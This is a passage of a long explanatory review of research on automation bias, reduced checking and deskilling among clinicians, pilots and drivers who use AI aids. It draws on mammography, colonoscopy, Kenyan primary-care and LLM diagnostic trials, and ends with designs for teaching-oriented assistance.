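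The United States relies more on general aviation rules. The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024, but it is not a regulation. Under the existing rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say, whatever software recommends. Beringer and Ball reminded their pilots of this before take-off, and 17 of the 32 still flew within 20 miles of the storm.

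## Do clinicians check less when an AI advises them?

Clinicians who use AI advice normally have the final say, as a pilot in command does, so hospitals rely on them to catch the software's mistakes. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, warns that this safeguard depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

The evidence seems to conflict. When researchers deliberately give clinicians wrong advice, many clinicians follow it. But trials in working clinics and screening programmes have found fewer errors with AI, or at least no sign of harm to patients.

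### When the advice arrives

Some software gives its answer before the clinician has formed a view. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an extreme case, in which an AI made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information. The study reports signs of overreliance. An early wrong suggestion could be especially harmful because the physician may then not ask the question whose answer would have exposed the mistake.

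Other systems check work that the clinician has already done. Clinicians can't copy a diagnosis from the software if they have to enter their own first, but they might put less effort into it because they know a check will follow. Some of these systems interrupt with an alert that the clinician must acknowledge. Such alerts are hard to miss, but people start to ignore them when they come too often, a problem covered later with the design of AI coaches.

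The AI can also work as a separate reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the case went to a discussion among radiologists, even if neither of the first two had flagged it. This kept the AI from influencing the first two readings, though it could still influence the discussion.

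### Doctors given partly wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors trained in AI respond when a language model is sometimes wrong. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), lists a planned sample of 50 doctors, randomly assigned to two groups of 25. All of them first took a course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They then worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received correct recommendations in every case, while the other received deliberately flawed ones in three.

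For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave one point for each plausible diagnosis and one or two points for each of the other answers, depending on how complete or correct it was. They turned the total into a percentage.

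The doctors who received some flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The final diagnosis earned at most two points and most of the score came from the reasoning around it, so this doesn't mean that they got 14 percent more diagnoses wrong. The drop on the cases with flawed advice was probably larger than 14 points, because the registered comparison covers all six cases. If these doctors did as well as the other group on the three cases with correct advice, they must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

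Their training evidently didn't protect them fully, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested another remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. That remedy, behavioral nudges, belongs with the discussion of design.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would have this effect. A doctor who reads a mistaken referral letter may also reason badly about the patient, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection is a good one because the trial compared wrong advice with right advice from the same AI, so it can't show whether the doctors trusted the advice more because it came from a machine.

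The trial also had no group working without advice, so it can't show that doctors did worse with flawed AI than they would have with none. Suppose doctors score 70 percent by themselves and 85 percent with correct advice. A group that scores 71 percent with partly wrong advice has lost nearly all the benefit of the AI but has done no worse than doctors working alone.

A trial with four groups of clinicians could answer both questions. The first group would receive no advice, the second correct AI advice, the third partly wrong AI advice, and the fourth the same text as the third, presented as a human colleague's opinion.

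| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Correct AI advice and no advice | The benefit of the AI when it is right |
| Partly wrong AI advice and no advice | Whether flawed AI is worse than none |
| Partly wrong AI advice and the same text from a colleague | Whether people trust a machine more than a person |

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes an earlier trial that did include a group without AI. It randomly assigned 22 physicians to read 16 written cases with or without an AI's list of ten diagnoses, which omitted the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. But with only 11 physicians in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it had no human adviser either.

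Whether doctors defer to AI in particular or to any confident advice makes little difference to a patient, but it affects which remedy a hospital should choose. Warnings about AI might help if the problem is specific to AI. If doctors defer to any confident answer, having them write down their own opinion before they see advice from any source may work better.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

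One proposed safeguard is for the AI to show why it reached its answer, so that clinicians can spot bad reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with deliberately biased AI in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, clinicians in 13 US states each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't keep up with the body's needs. They decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

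Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises results showing that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model and its explanations than without AI, but 11.3 points less accurate with a systematically biased model. Adding explanations to the biased model did not reverse this loss.

This trial compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI, which avoids one weakness of the trial by Qazi and colleagues. The biased model made clinicians less accurate than they were alone, so the harm went beyond losing the benefit of good advice. But the trial didn't compare the AI's wrong advice with wrong advice from a human colleague, so it doesn't resolve the point raised by Zwaan and colleagues either.

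### Radiologists who follow a wrong rating

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a scale called BI-RADS. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the product didn't exist, and the researchers controlled its suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

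| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap comes from losing useful help. The suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of the 40 cases, which is probably far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and radiologists might trust a more reliable product more.

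A wrong rating doesn't always harm the patient, because two neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step, such as a biopsy. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, therefore grouped categories that call for similar treatment. It counted answers that matched the AI's mistake as automation bias. This probably overestimates the bias, because some trainees would have made the same mistake without the AI.

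Experts may find it easier to dismiss a false alarm than a false rating. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

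The result for the experts is uncertain because there were only 30 readings at each level of experience, but it has a plausible explanation. The AI marked a particular spot, so an expert could look there and see that it was harmless. When software misses something, it marks no spot to check, so the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the software.

### Evidence from eye tracking

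Wrong answers don't prove that someone looked less carefully. A radiologist might examine a scan thoroughly, feel unsure, and then defer to the software. RSNA (2023), the radiology society that published the experiment, reported that Dratsch's team planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists decide.

In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI failed to flag a cancer. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This is the most direct evidence that clinicians check less, because the study recorded where they looked.

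A rough calculation shows what such a change could cost. Suppose an AI flags 80 percent of cancers and radiologists act on every correct flag. Radiologists alone miss 29 percent of cancers. If they still found 71 percent of what the AI missed, the pair would miss 5.8 percent (20 percent × 29 percent). If they find only 39 percent of it, the pair misses 12.2 percent:

offset = 1 − (29 − 12.2) ÷ (29 − 5.8) = 0.28

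The AI still more than halves the number of missed cancers, but reduced checking takes away over a quarter of the gain. The true loss could be smaller, because the cancers an AI misses may be harder than average for people to spot too. On these figures, radiologists would do better with an AI than without one only if it flagged more than about 52 percent of cancers.

Some apparent lapses may reflect a change in how suspicious readers are. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Working in pairs with a discussion at the end, they found 81 percent of the cancers without AI and 75 percent with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed.

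But false alarms also fell, from 124 to 53. Radiologists had cleared 98 percent of these healthy women in ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer. In the experiment, radiologists without AI cleared only 67 percent, presumably because they were finding cancer so often that they became more suspicious. With the AI, which the researchers had set to perform like a radiologist in ordinary screening, they cleared 86 percent. They may have looked just as hard with it but required stronger evidence before calling a woman back.

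*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in the treatment of infections, describes a study of real patients whose automated heart readings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians caught most of the mistakes, but they accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs.

### Better detection in Swedish breast screening

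AI advice should help less in routine use if it makes radiologists less careful. The largest test is a randomised trial of almost 106,000 Swedish women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial compared AI-supported screening with the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

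The AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read the rest. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
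| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but the difference in the rate of often more aggressive cancers found between screenings was not. The researchers had set out to show that AI wouldn't make this second rate much worse, and the results supported that.

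AI seems to have increased the number of cancers found at screening by more than it reduced the number diagnosed between screenings. Lund University counted 82 cancers between screenings with AI and 93 without. Combined with the reported percentages, those counts imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer diagnosed between screenings. Without AI, the rest of the additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, when they could have been harder to treat, or they might have grown so slowly that they never caused trouble. Longer follow-up would be needed to tell.

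Like the Texas crash figures, these results already include any harm from complacency, but we can't tell from them how much of the benefit it offset. Even so, the programme did at least as well as two radiologists without AI.

### An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

Researchers have now run similar tests on language models. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult, which runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while a clinician types notes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. When the clinician moves on from a field, such as the diagnosis, the tool shows a green tick for no concern or a yellow bell for advice that the clinician may open. If it detects a serious problem, it shows a red message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

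*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians at each clinic to receive it. Outside physicians then reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which visits had AI.

Diagnostic errors were 16 percent less common with AI, and treatment errors were 13 percent less common. The study's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. In a call eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that wasn't significant. Only about 40 percent of patients answered the call.

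The reviewers saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI wrote longer ones, so better notes could have made the care look better than it was. Reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

The study gives one of the best tests of whether clinicians become careless when they know that software will check their work. Carelessness should have made the tool's first response red more often over time, but the share of visits with a red first response fell from 45 to 35 percent in the AI group. It stayed at 45 to 50 percent in the other group, where the tool ran without showing clinicians anything. Part of the fall may have come from clinicians learning to write notes that passed the tool's checks, much as drivers learn to do with a monitor, but the results show no sign that clinicians left more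 mistakes for the tool to catch.

Clinicians are more likely to become complacent when they see a green tick. Reviewers found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where the tool's final verdict on treatment was green, whether or not the clinician could see it. A clinician who takes green as a guarantee would miss these errors. Researchers could test for complacency by taking visits where the first response was green and comparing later errors between clinicians who saw the tick and those given the silent version, which hid it.

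### Clinicians who ignore good advice

A larger problem at Penda was that clinicians ignored correct warnings. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left nearly as many serious problems unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda then sped up the tool, coached staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool, compared with 40 percent among those without it.

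*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda, without extra incentives to use the tool. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. The two groups had very different numbers of patients at some clinics. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the AI may have prevented some failures or made no difference.

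As in the earlier study, experts who reviewed the notes judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 19.5 percent of the alerts fully and 57.3 percent partly. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72 percent of cases.

The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that clinicians accept whatever the software recommends. But a red alert always contradicts something the clinician has already written, and people may defend their own decision more strongly than they would resist an answer given to them at the start. Acting on an alert also takes effort, whereas accepting a suggested diagnosis saves effort.

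Sometimes the tool led people to look harder. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart murmur "on any other day", and credited the AI that double-checks her work. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. This is one person's account of one patient.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, also found that good advice doesn't necessarily change physicians' decisions. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Access didn't significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Physicians may have kept their first opinion when the model disagreed, or may not have known how to ask it for help.

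Some researchers conclude that human review can make AI less accurate. In a 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, described by Medical Economics, they argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than the two together. If so, more checking isn't always safer. A clinician who overrules the software ten times and is right only twice would do better to follow it. Clinicians protect patients by telling good advice from bad, and a high rate of agreement or overruling doesn't show whether they can.

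### Why trials of planted errors and trials of outcomes differ

A trial with planted errors asks what happens when the AI is wrong. An outcome trial asks what happens overall, with the AI making mistakes as often as it does in practice. The two are connected by the share of advice that is wrong, w:

net gain = (1 − w) × gain from good advice − w × loss from bad advice

Jabbour and colleagues measured a gain of 4.4 points when clinicians received advice from the standard model and a loss of 11.3 points when they received it from the biased one. At those rates, clinicians break even when 28 percent of the advice comes from a biased model. If only 5 percent does, they gain about 3.6 points overall.

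So the same clinicians could be badly misled by wrong advice and still do better with the AI than without it. The planted-error trials are consistent with the Swedish result, but that result doesn't show that radiologists would catch a serious fault in the software.

This calculation assumes that the loss from each piece of bad advice stays the same as bad advice becomes rarer. But the cockpit experiments with steady automation suggest that the loss may grow, because people have fewer chances to learn that the software can be wrong. If the loss doubled to 22.6 points, the net gain at 5 percent would be about 3.1 points instead of 3.6. Better software can therefore be safer on average while leaving people less able to deal with its remaining mistakes.

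A hospital's overall error rate could also fall while some patients do worse than before. This could happen if the software is wrong mainly about one kind of patient, such as those with a rare disease. A trial of outcomes would need a very large number of these patients to detect the harm, but researchers can plant the error in a few dozen written cases. Agweyu and colleagues say that their trial was too small to detect rare harms.

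### Is any of this risk compensation?

Clinicians who took more risks because they felt the AI protected them might examine patients more quickly, order fewer tests or treat someone they would once have referred to a specialist.

The Kenyan studies come closest to testing whether clinicians examine patients more briefly when they have AI, and they found no sign of it. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. In the later trial, it took 11 minutes in both groups. Visit length is an imperfect measure, because clinicians spent some of the time responding to the tool and could have shortened the physical examination. But reviewers in the 2025 study found 32 percent fewer errors in history-taking and examination with AI, and 10 percent fewer in ordering tests, whereas risk compensation would be expected to increase these errors.

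None of the trials described here measured whether clinicians took on harder cases. The experiments with written cases or stored images couldn't have, because the researchers chose the cases. A hospital could test this by giving the AI to randomly chosen clinicians and recording how ill their patients are, how many they refer elsewhere and which procedures they attempt. If the clinicians with AI kept more of the difficult patients, their error rate might rise even if the AI made them better at treating any particular patient.

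The eye-tracking study is evidence that the radiologists checked less, but it doesn't show whether they knew it. Some may have decided to save time on scans the AI had passed, which would be close to risk compensation, though the patient carries the risk. Others may have believed they were searching as carefully as ever. Researchers could ask radiologists how thoroughly they had examined each scan, then compare their answers with their recorded eye movements.

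In Sweden, the screening programme openly decided to check less, using the AI's risk scores to drop the second radiologist from most examinations. An employer makes a similar trade when it sends trucks out in snow because they have collision alarms. But the Swedish researchers compared the new arrangement with the old one in a randomised trial, and showed that cancers diagnosed between screenings had not become much more common.

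## Does AI help build skill or erode it?

A radiologist who searches less carefully while an AI is running might search as well as ever once it is turned off. But the habit might also persist, and the ability might fade over time. Researchers can't tell these outcomes apart by measuring only with the AI on, so they have to measure again with it off.

Suppose a driver has 10 serious events per 10,000 km before a company installs a coaching system and 6 while it runs. If the driver has 7 after the company removes it, three-quarters of the improvement was learning. If the number returns to 10, the driver was relying on the system. If it rises to 12, the driver is worse unaided than before the company installed it, which may be deskilling.

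The test needs a comparison group that never had the aid, because the traffic or the patients may have changed in the meantime. It also measures performance, which depends on effort as well as ability. Someone who has only stopped trying could recover in a day, without the practice needed to regain a lost ability.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspected growths on the screen.

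*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system for a trial in late 2021. Afterwards, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers reviewed records from about three months before and three months after the change, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the AI in place.

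| Period | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 percent |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4 percent |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3 percent |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

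Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. But that experiment measured people while they were using AI. The Polish study also had no centres that went without AI throughout, so something else may have changed over the winter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, makes the same general point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

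The caseload did change. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The endoscopists may not have been busier overall, since they had stopped doing screening examinations, but they may have worked faster. The researchers had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which is when they do most of the searching.

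The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. They were slightly younger, and people under 60 had adenomas less than half as often as older people. But more of the new patients were men, who have adenomas more often. The adjustment accounts for age and sex, but it can't account well for the reason for the examination, which was missing from the records of 37 percent of patients.

The results with AI on don't settle the matter. An earlier randomised trial found that this system raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms. In Poland, the rate was 13 percent higher with AI than without it. It was still lower than before the AI arrived, but that difference was not statistically significant. Both later rates would be low if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the endoscopists had become less careful and the AI only partly made up for it.

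The fall was also uneven. Among the five women, detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Among the 14 men, it went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The centres that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a few unusually good months are followed by more ordinary ones.

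Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. They were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they hadn't stopped practising. The researchers argue against other causes by saying that the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a few months, but that also makes it hard to believe that AI eroded those skills so quickly. It seems more likely that the endoscopists made less effort on days without AI. A hospital could test this by turning the system off for a few weeks and seeing whether detection recovered.

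If AI caused unaided performance to fall, trials that compare AI with unaided work at the same centre exaggerate its benefit. In the second period, detection was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it, but still 3.1 points lower than before AI arrived.

### Replies and a longer study from Japan

In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that clinicians who hand a task to a reliable tool practise it less and shift their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less time scanning each frame for growths and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. That is a reasonable use of AI, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the endoscopists did anything better. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

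The main evidence against deskilling comes from a study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes. They followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 colonoscopies, matched so that patients examined with and without AI were similar. Detection without AI improved among endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients at the start, and stayed about the same among the rest.

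Three years is a much better test of lasting skill than three months. But this study was also observational, and its team included people who had developed the AI. Endoscopists can improve over three years for many reasons, so the study is better evidence against a large loss of skill than for AI having taught the endoscopists anything.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a later letter, raises a different concern about the Japanese data. Without AI, endoscopists found larger adenomas and cancers more often, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

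The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI didn't necessarily cause it. Invasive cancers are often hard to overlook, so a twofold gap might mean that more patients with cancer happened to be examined without AI, even though the letter describes the groups as well matched. The letter's broader warning is sound. The adenoma detection rate is a proxy for preventing cancer, and an AI that finds mostly tiny growths could raise the rate without preventing many cancers. In Poland, too, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed while the overall detection rate fell.

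### Which skills do pilots lose?

Airlines have used automation for much longer than hospitals have used AI. Casner and colleagues reported in 2014 that airline pilots' hand-flying held up better than the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. However, in their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

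Tests of manual skill can miss the loss of other skills. An airline that checks only whether pilots can hold a course by hand may miss a pilot who no longer knows what to do next. In colonoscopy, the AI takes over part of the looking while the endoscopist still steers the tube, so a test of instrument handling would probably show nothing wrong.

### Truck drivers after the coaching stopped

The Virginia Tech field test of lights and coaching, whose early results appear above among the vendors' claims, also followed drivers after researchers removed the system. The test included a baseline month, nine months of coaching, and two months after the removal. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) reports that the reduction in severe events grew after the removal, from 64 to 73 percent in fleet A and from 37 to 69 percent in fleet H. Both sets of figures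 seem to be measured against the baseline month.

These results look like learning, but they come from few drivers. According to FMCSA's *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Data to Assess Distraction and Drowsiness in Drivers* (2021), fleet A had 58 drivers and fleet H had 18, and both delivered groceries. Several other fleets took part for six months or less, which was too short for the full schedule. Two coach operators stayed for at least a year, but the magazine gives no results for them. The whole project had 245 drivers. Trade accounts give a figure of 354, but they seem to have added 182 trucks to 172 truck drivers.

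Fleet H also improved much more after the coaching ended, which is strange. The drivers may have needed time to absorb what they had learned. But if the baseline month was unusually bad, events would have fallen whatever the company did, and with only 18 drivers, a few severe events could change the percentage a lot. Neither fleet had a comparison group to rule this out.

Drivers may also have stayed careful after the coaching ended for reasons unrelated to skill. They probably still felt watched, because the researchers kept recording to count events, using five cameras, one of them aimed at the driver's face. They may also have expected their employer to bring the monitoring system back.

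The NIOSH trial is better evidence because it had comparison sites. After the lights and coaching ended, with cameras still running at all sites, serious clips became slightly rarer again at the coached sites and slightly more common at the comparison sites. Most of the improvement in the Pennsylvania trial also lasted through six weeks without messages or payments. But many drivers in Belgium and Vietnam returned to their old habits when researchers switched off their driver assistance. The effects of coaching after the event may last longer because drivers have to work out what they did wrong instead of relying on an alarm to detect it.

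### Help that is designed to teach

A system that shares control with a person is harder to learn from. In the usual design, a computer blends its own steering and pedal inputs with the driver's:

input to the car = α × expert's input + (1 − α) × student's input

Here α is the level of assistance. If α is 0.8 and the student turns the wheel 10 degrees when the computer's expert would turn it 20, the car responds as if the wheel had turned 18 degrees. The car takes the bend neatly, so the student may conclude that 10 degrees was about right.

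Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, propose an algorithm that tries to keep the student safe and teach at the same time. It begins by estimating how much a student could learn in each situation, such as a particular position and speed on a racetrack:

learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn most from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone. The difference between students' performance with and without help is small on an easy straight, where they do well either way, and in a skid that even the computer can't correct. It may be large in a fast, tight bend. The algorithm rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

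The computer then compares several short paths the car could take next. It scores each path by giving equal weight to its average learnability and to how well it serves the task, for example by keeping the lap fast. Suppose one path has a learnability of 0.2 and a task score of 0.9, so its overall score is 0.55. Another runs a little wide into the bend, with a learnability of 0.7 and a task score of 0.6, so its overall score is 0.65. The computer nudges the car towards the second path, then repeats the comparison as the car moves.

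Finally, the algorithm reduces its help where there is most to learn:

new α = α × (1 − learnability)

When α is 0.8 and learnability is 0.7, the level of help falls to 0.24, so the student supplies about three-quarters of the input and can see its effect.

The weak point is the definition of learnability, which measures how much the computer's help improves the result, not how much the person learns. A bend might be easy for the computer but far too hard for a beginner. The algorithm would give that bend a high learnability score and withdraw help there, even though the beginner might crash and learn little.

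Srivastava and colleagues first tried the method on simulated students learning to land a spacecraft. These students landed better unaided than those trained with three other kinds of assistance or with none. They also crashed less during training than those with no assistance. The researchers then tested 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half learned to drive fast around a racetrack and half learned to parallel park. Each group was split evenly among three methods, ten people to a method: the new algorithm, ordinary blending with α at 0.8, and practice without help.

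To test how people drove once any help was removed, the racing task had everyone drive two laps unaided, two practice laps with their assigned method, and two more unaided. Lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with blending. They improved even more with unaided practice, but people who practised alone had more than twice as many collisions during practice. The new method also did more than unaided practice to make people drive smoothly and more like an expert.

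In the parking task, people practised four times before researchers tested them. From a starting angle they hadn't practised, they improved more than seven times as much with the new method as with blending. From the familiar angle, the advantage was less clear. During practice, people using the new method had fewer collisions than those without help, but more than those with blending.

The multiples of five and seven are so large partly because people learned so little from blending, in which the computer did most of the driving. The parking version was also simpler than the full algorithm. It chose the most instructive of eight starting positions, all of which had the same task score. A human instructor who knew the right position could do that without AI. For both tasks, the estimates of learnability came from earlier novices and didn't adapt to the person driving.

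The experiments show that safe help and real practice conflict less than they seem to, though someone who only wants a faster lap is better off practising alone when collisions do no harm, as in a simulator. The experiments lasted about an hour and involved people learning a skill, so they don't show whether the method keeps an expert's skill from fading over months.

### A safety filter that drivers hardly notice

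*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) presents a safety filter for racing drivers. The filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the car can still avoid leaving the track or hitting another car. It looks for the safe input closest to what the driver is already doing, so it intervenes earlier and more gently than a conventional filter, which waits until the last moment and then takes over completely.

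In a study of 83 people in a realistic racing simulator, the filter made driving safer than it was with no assistance and left people more satisfied, without reducing their sense of control. They also felt more in control with it than with a conventional filter.

That comfort could hold back unassisted skill. Inexperienced drivers often brake too late for a hairpin bend, and the filter brakes for them. If it does so smoothly, they may finish the day believing they have learned where to brake. An abrupt takeover is unpleasant, but the driver at least knows that something went wrong. Srivastava and colleagues' algorithm would instead tend to reduce its help at such a bend if it estimated that the driver could learn there.

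Feeling in control is therefore a poor measure of learning. To find out whether the filter helps or harms skill, researchers could have some people practise with it and others without it, then ask everyone to drive several laps unaided.

### When lost skill matters

Few people worry that they can no longer do long division, because a calculator is nearly always at hand and nearly always right. Losing a skill matters more when the aid is often missing. If u is the share of work that people do without it, then:

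net gain = (1 − u) × gain with the aid − u × loss without it

Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic's detection rate rose that much in colonoscopies with AI and fell 6 points in those without it, its overall rate would still rise if it did fewer than about 57 percent of its colonoscopies without AI. But if detection with AI is also lower than before, as in the Polish figures, the overall rate falls however often the clinic uses AI. The clinic therefore needs to know its detection rate from before it adopted AI, which many clinics already using AI may no longer be able to measure.

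Skill also matters while the aid is running, because someone has to notice when it is wrong. An endoscopist whose AI fails to mark an adenoma needs to be as good at spotting growths as one working alone. The trials of wrong diagnostic advice suggest that people may not use the skill they have, and they can't use skill they have lost or never acquired. This makes the question more serious for trainees, whom neither colonoscopy study covered.

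The danger of losing a skill depends on how suddenly the aid can fail, as well as how often people work without it. A clinic can postpone routine colonoscopies until someone repairs its AI. A pilot whose automation fails in cloud has to fly the aircraft by hand at once, even if that happens only once in a career.

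## How should an AI coach be designed and tested?

The losses described so far have different causes, so no single design can prevent them all. A louder alarm may get a distracted driver to look up, but it does nothing about a driver who speeds because the alarm is there. Most remedies also take up time or irritate people.

### Getting clinicians to check the advice

One way to reduce automation bias is to show people when the software is likely to be wrong. The randomised trial of behavioural nudges mentioned earlier, with 72 physicians, tested two such signals: the language model's baseline accuracy and a colour showing the model's confidence.

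Colouring suggestions by the model's confidence helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions, ten of them wrong, and marks 20 as doubtful. If eight of the mistakes are among those 20, a physician can find most of the mistakes by checking a fifth of the cases. If the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, only about two of the mistakes will be marked. The other eight will look safe, and the physician may check them less carefully than if there were no colours. A hospital that tries such colours should therefore count separately the errors that clinicians miss among the suggestions marked as safe.

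The AI can also criticise the clinician's reasoning instead of only giving an answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to do this. The physician and the AI each analysed the same written case. The AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the physician could question the AI before giving a final answer.

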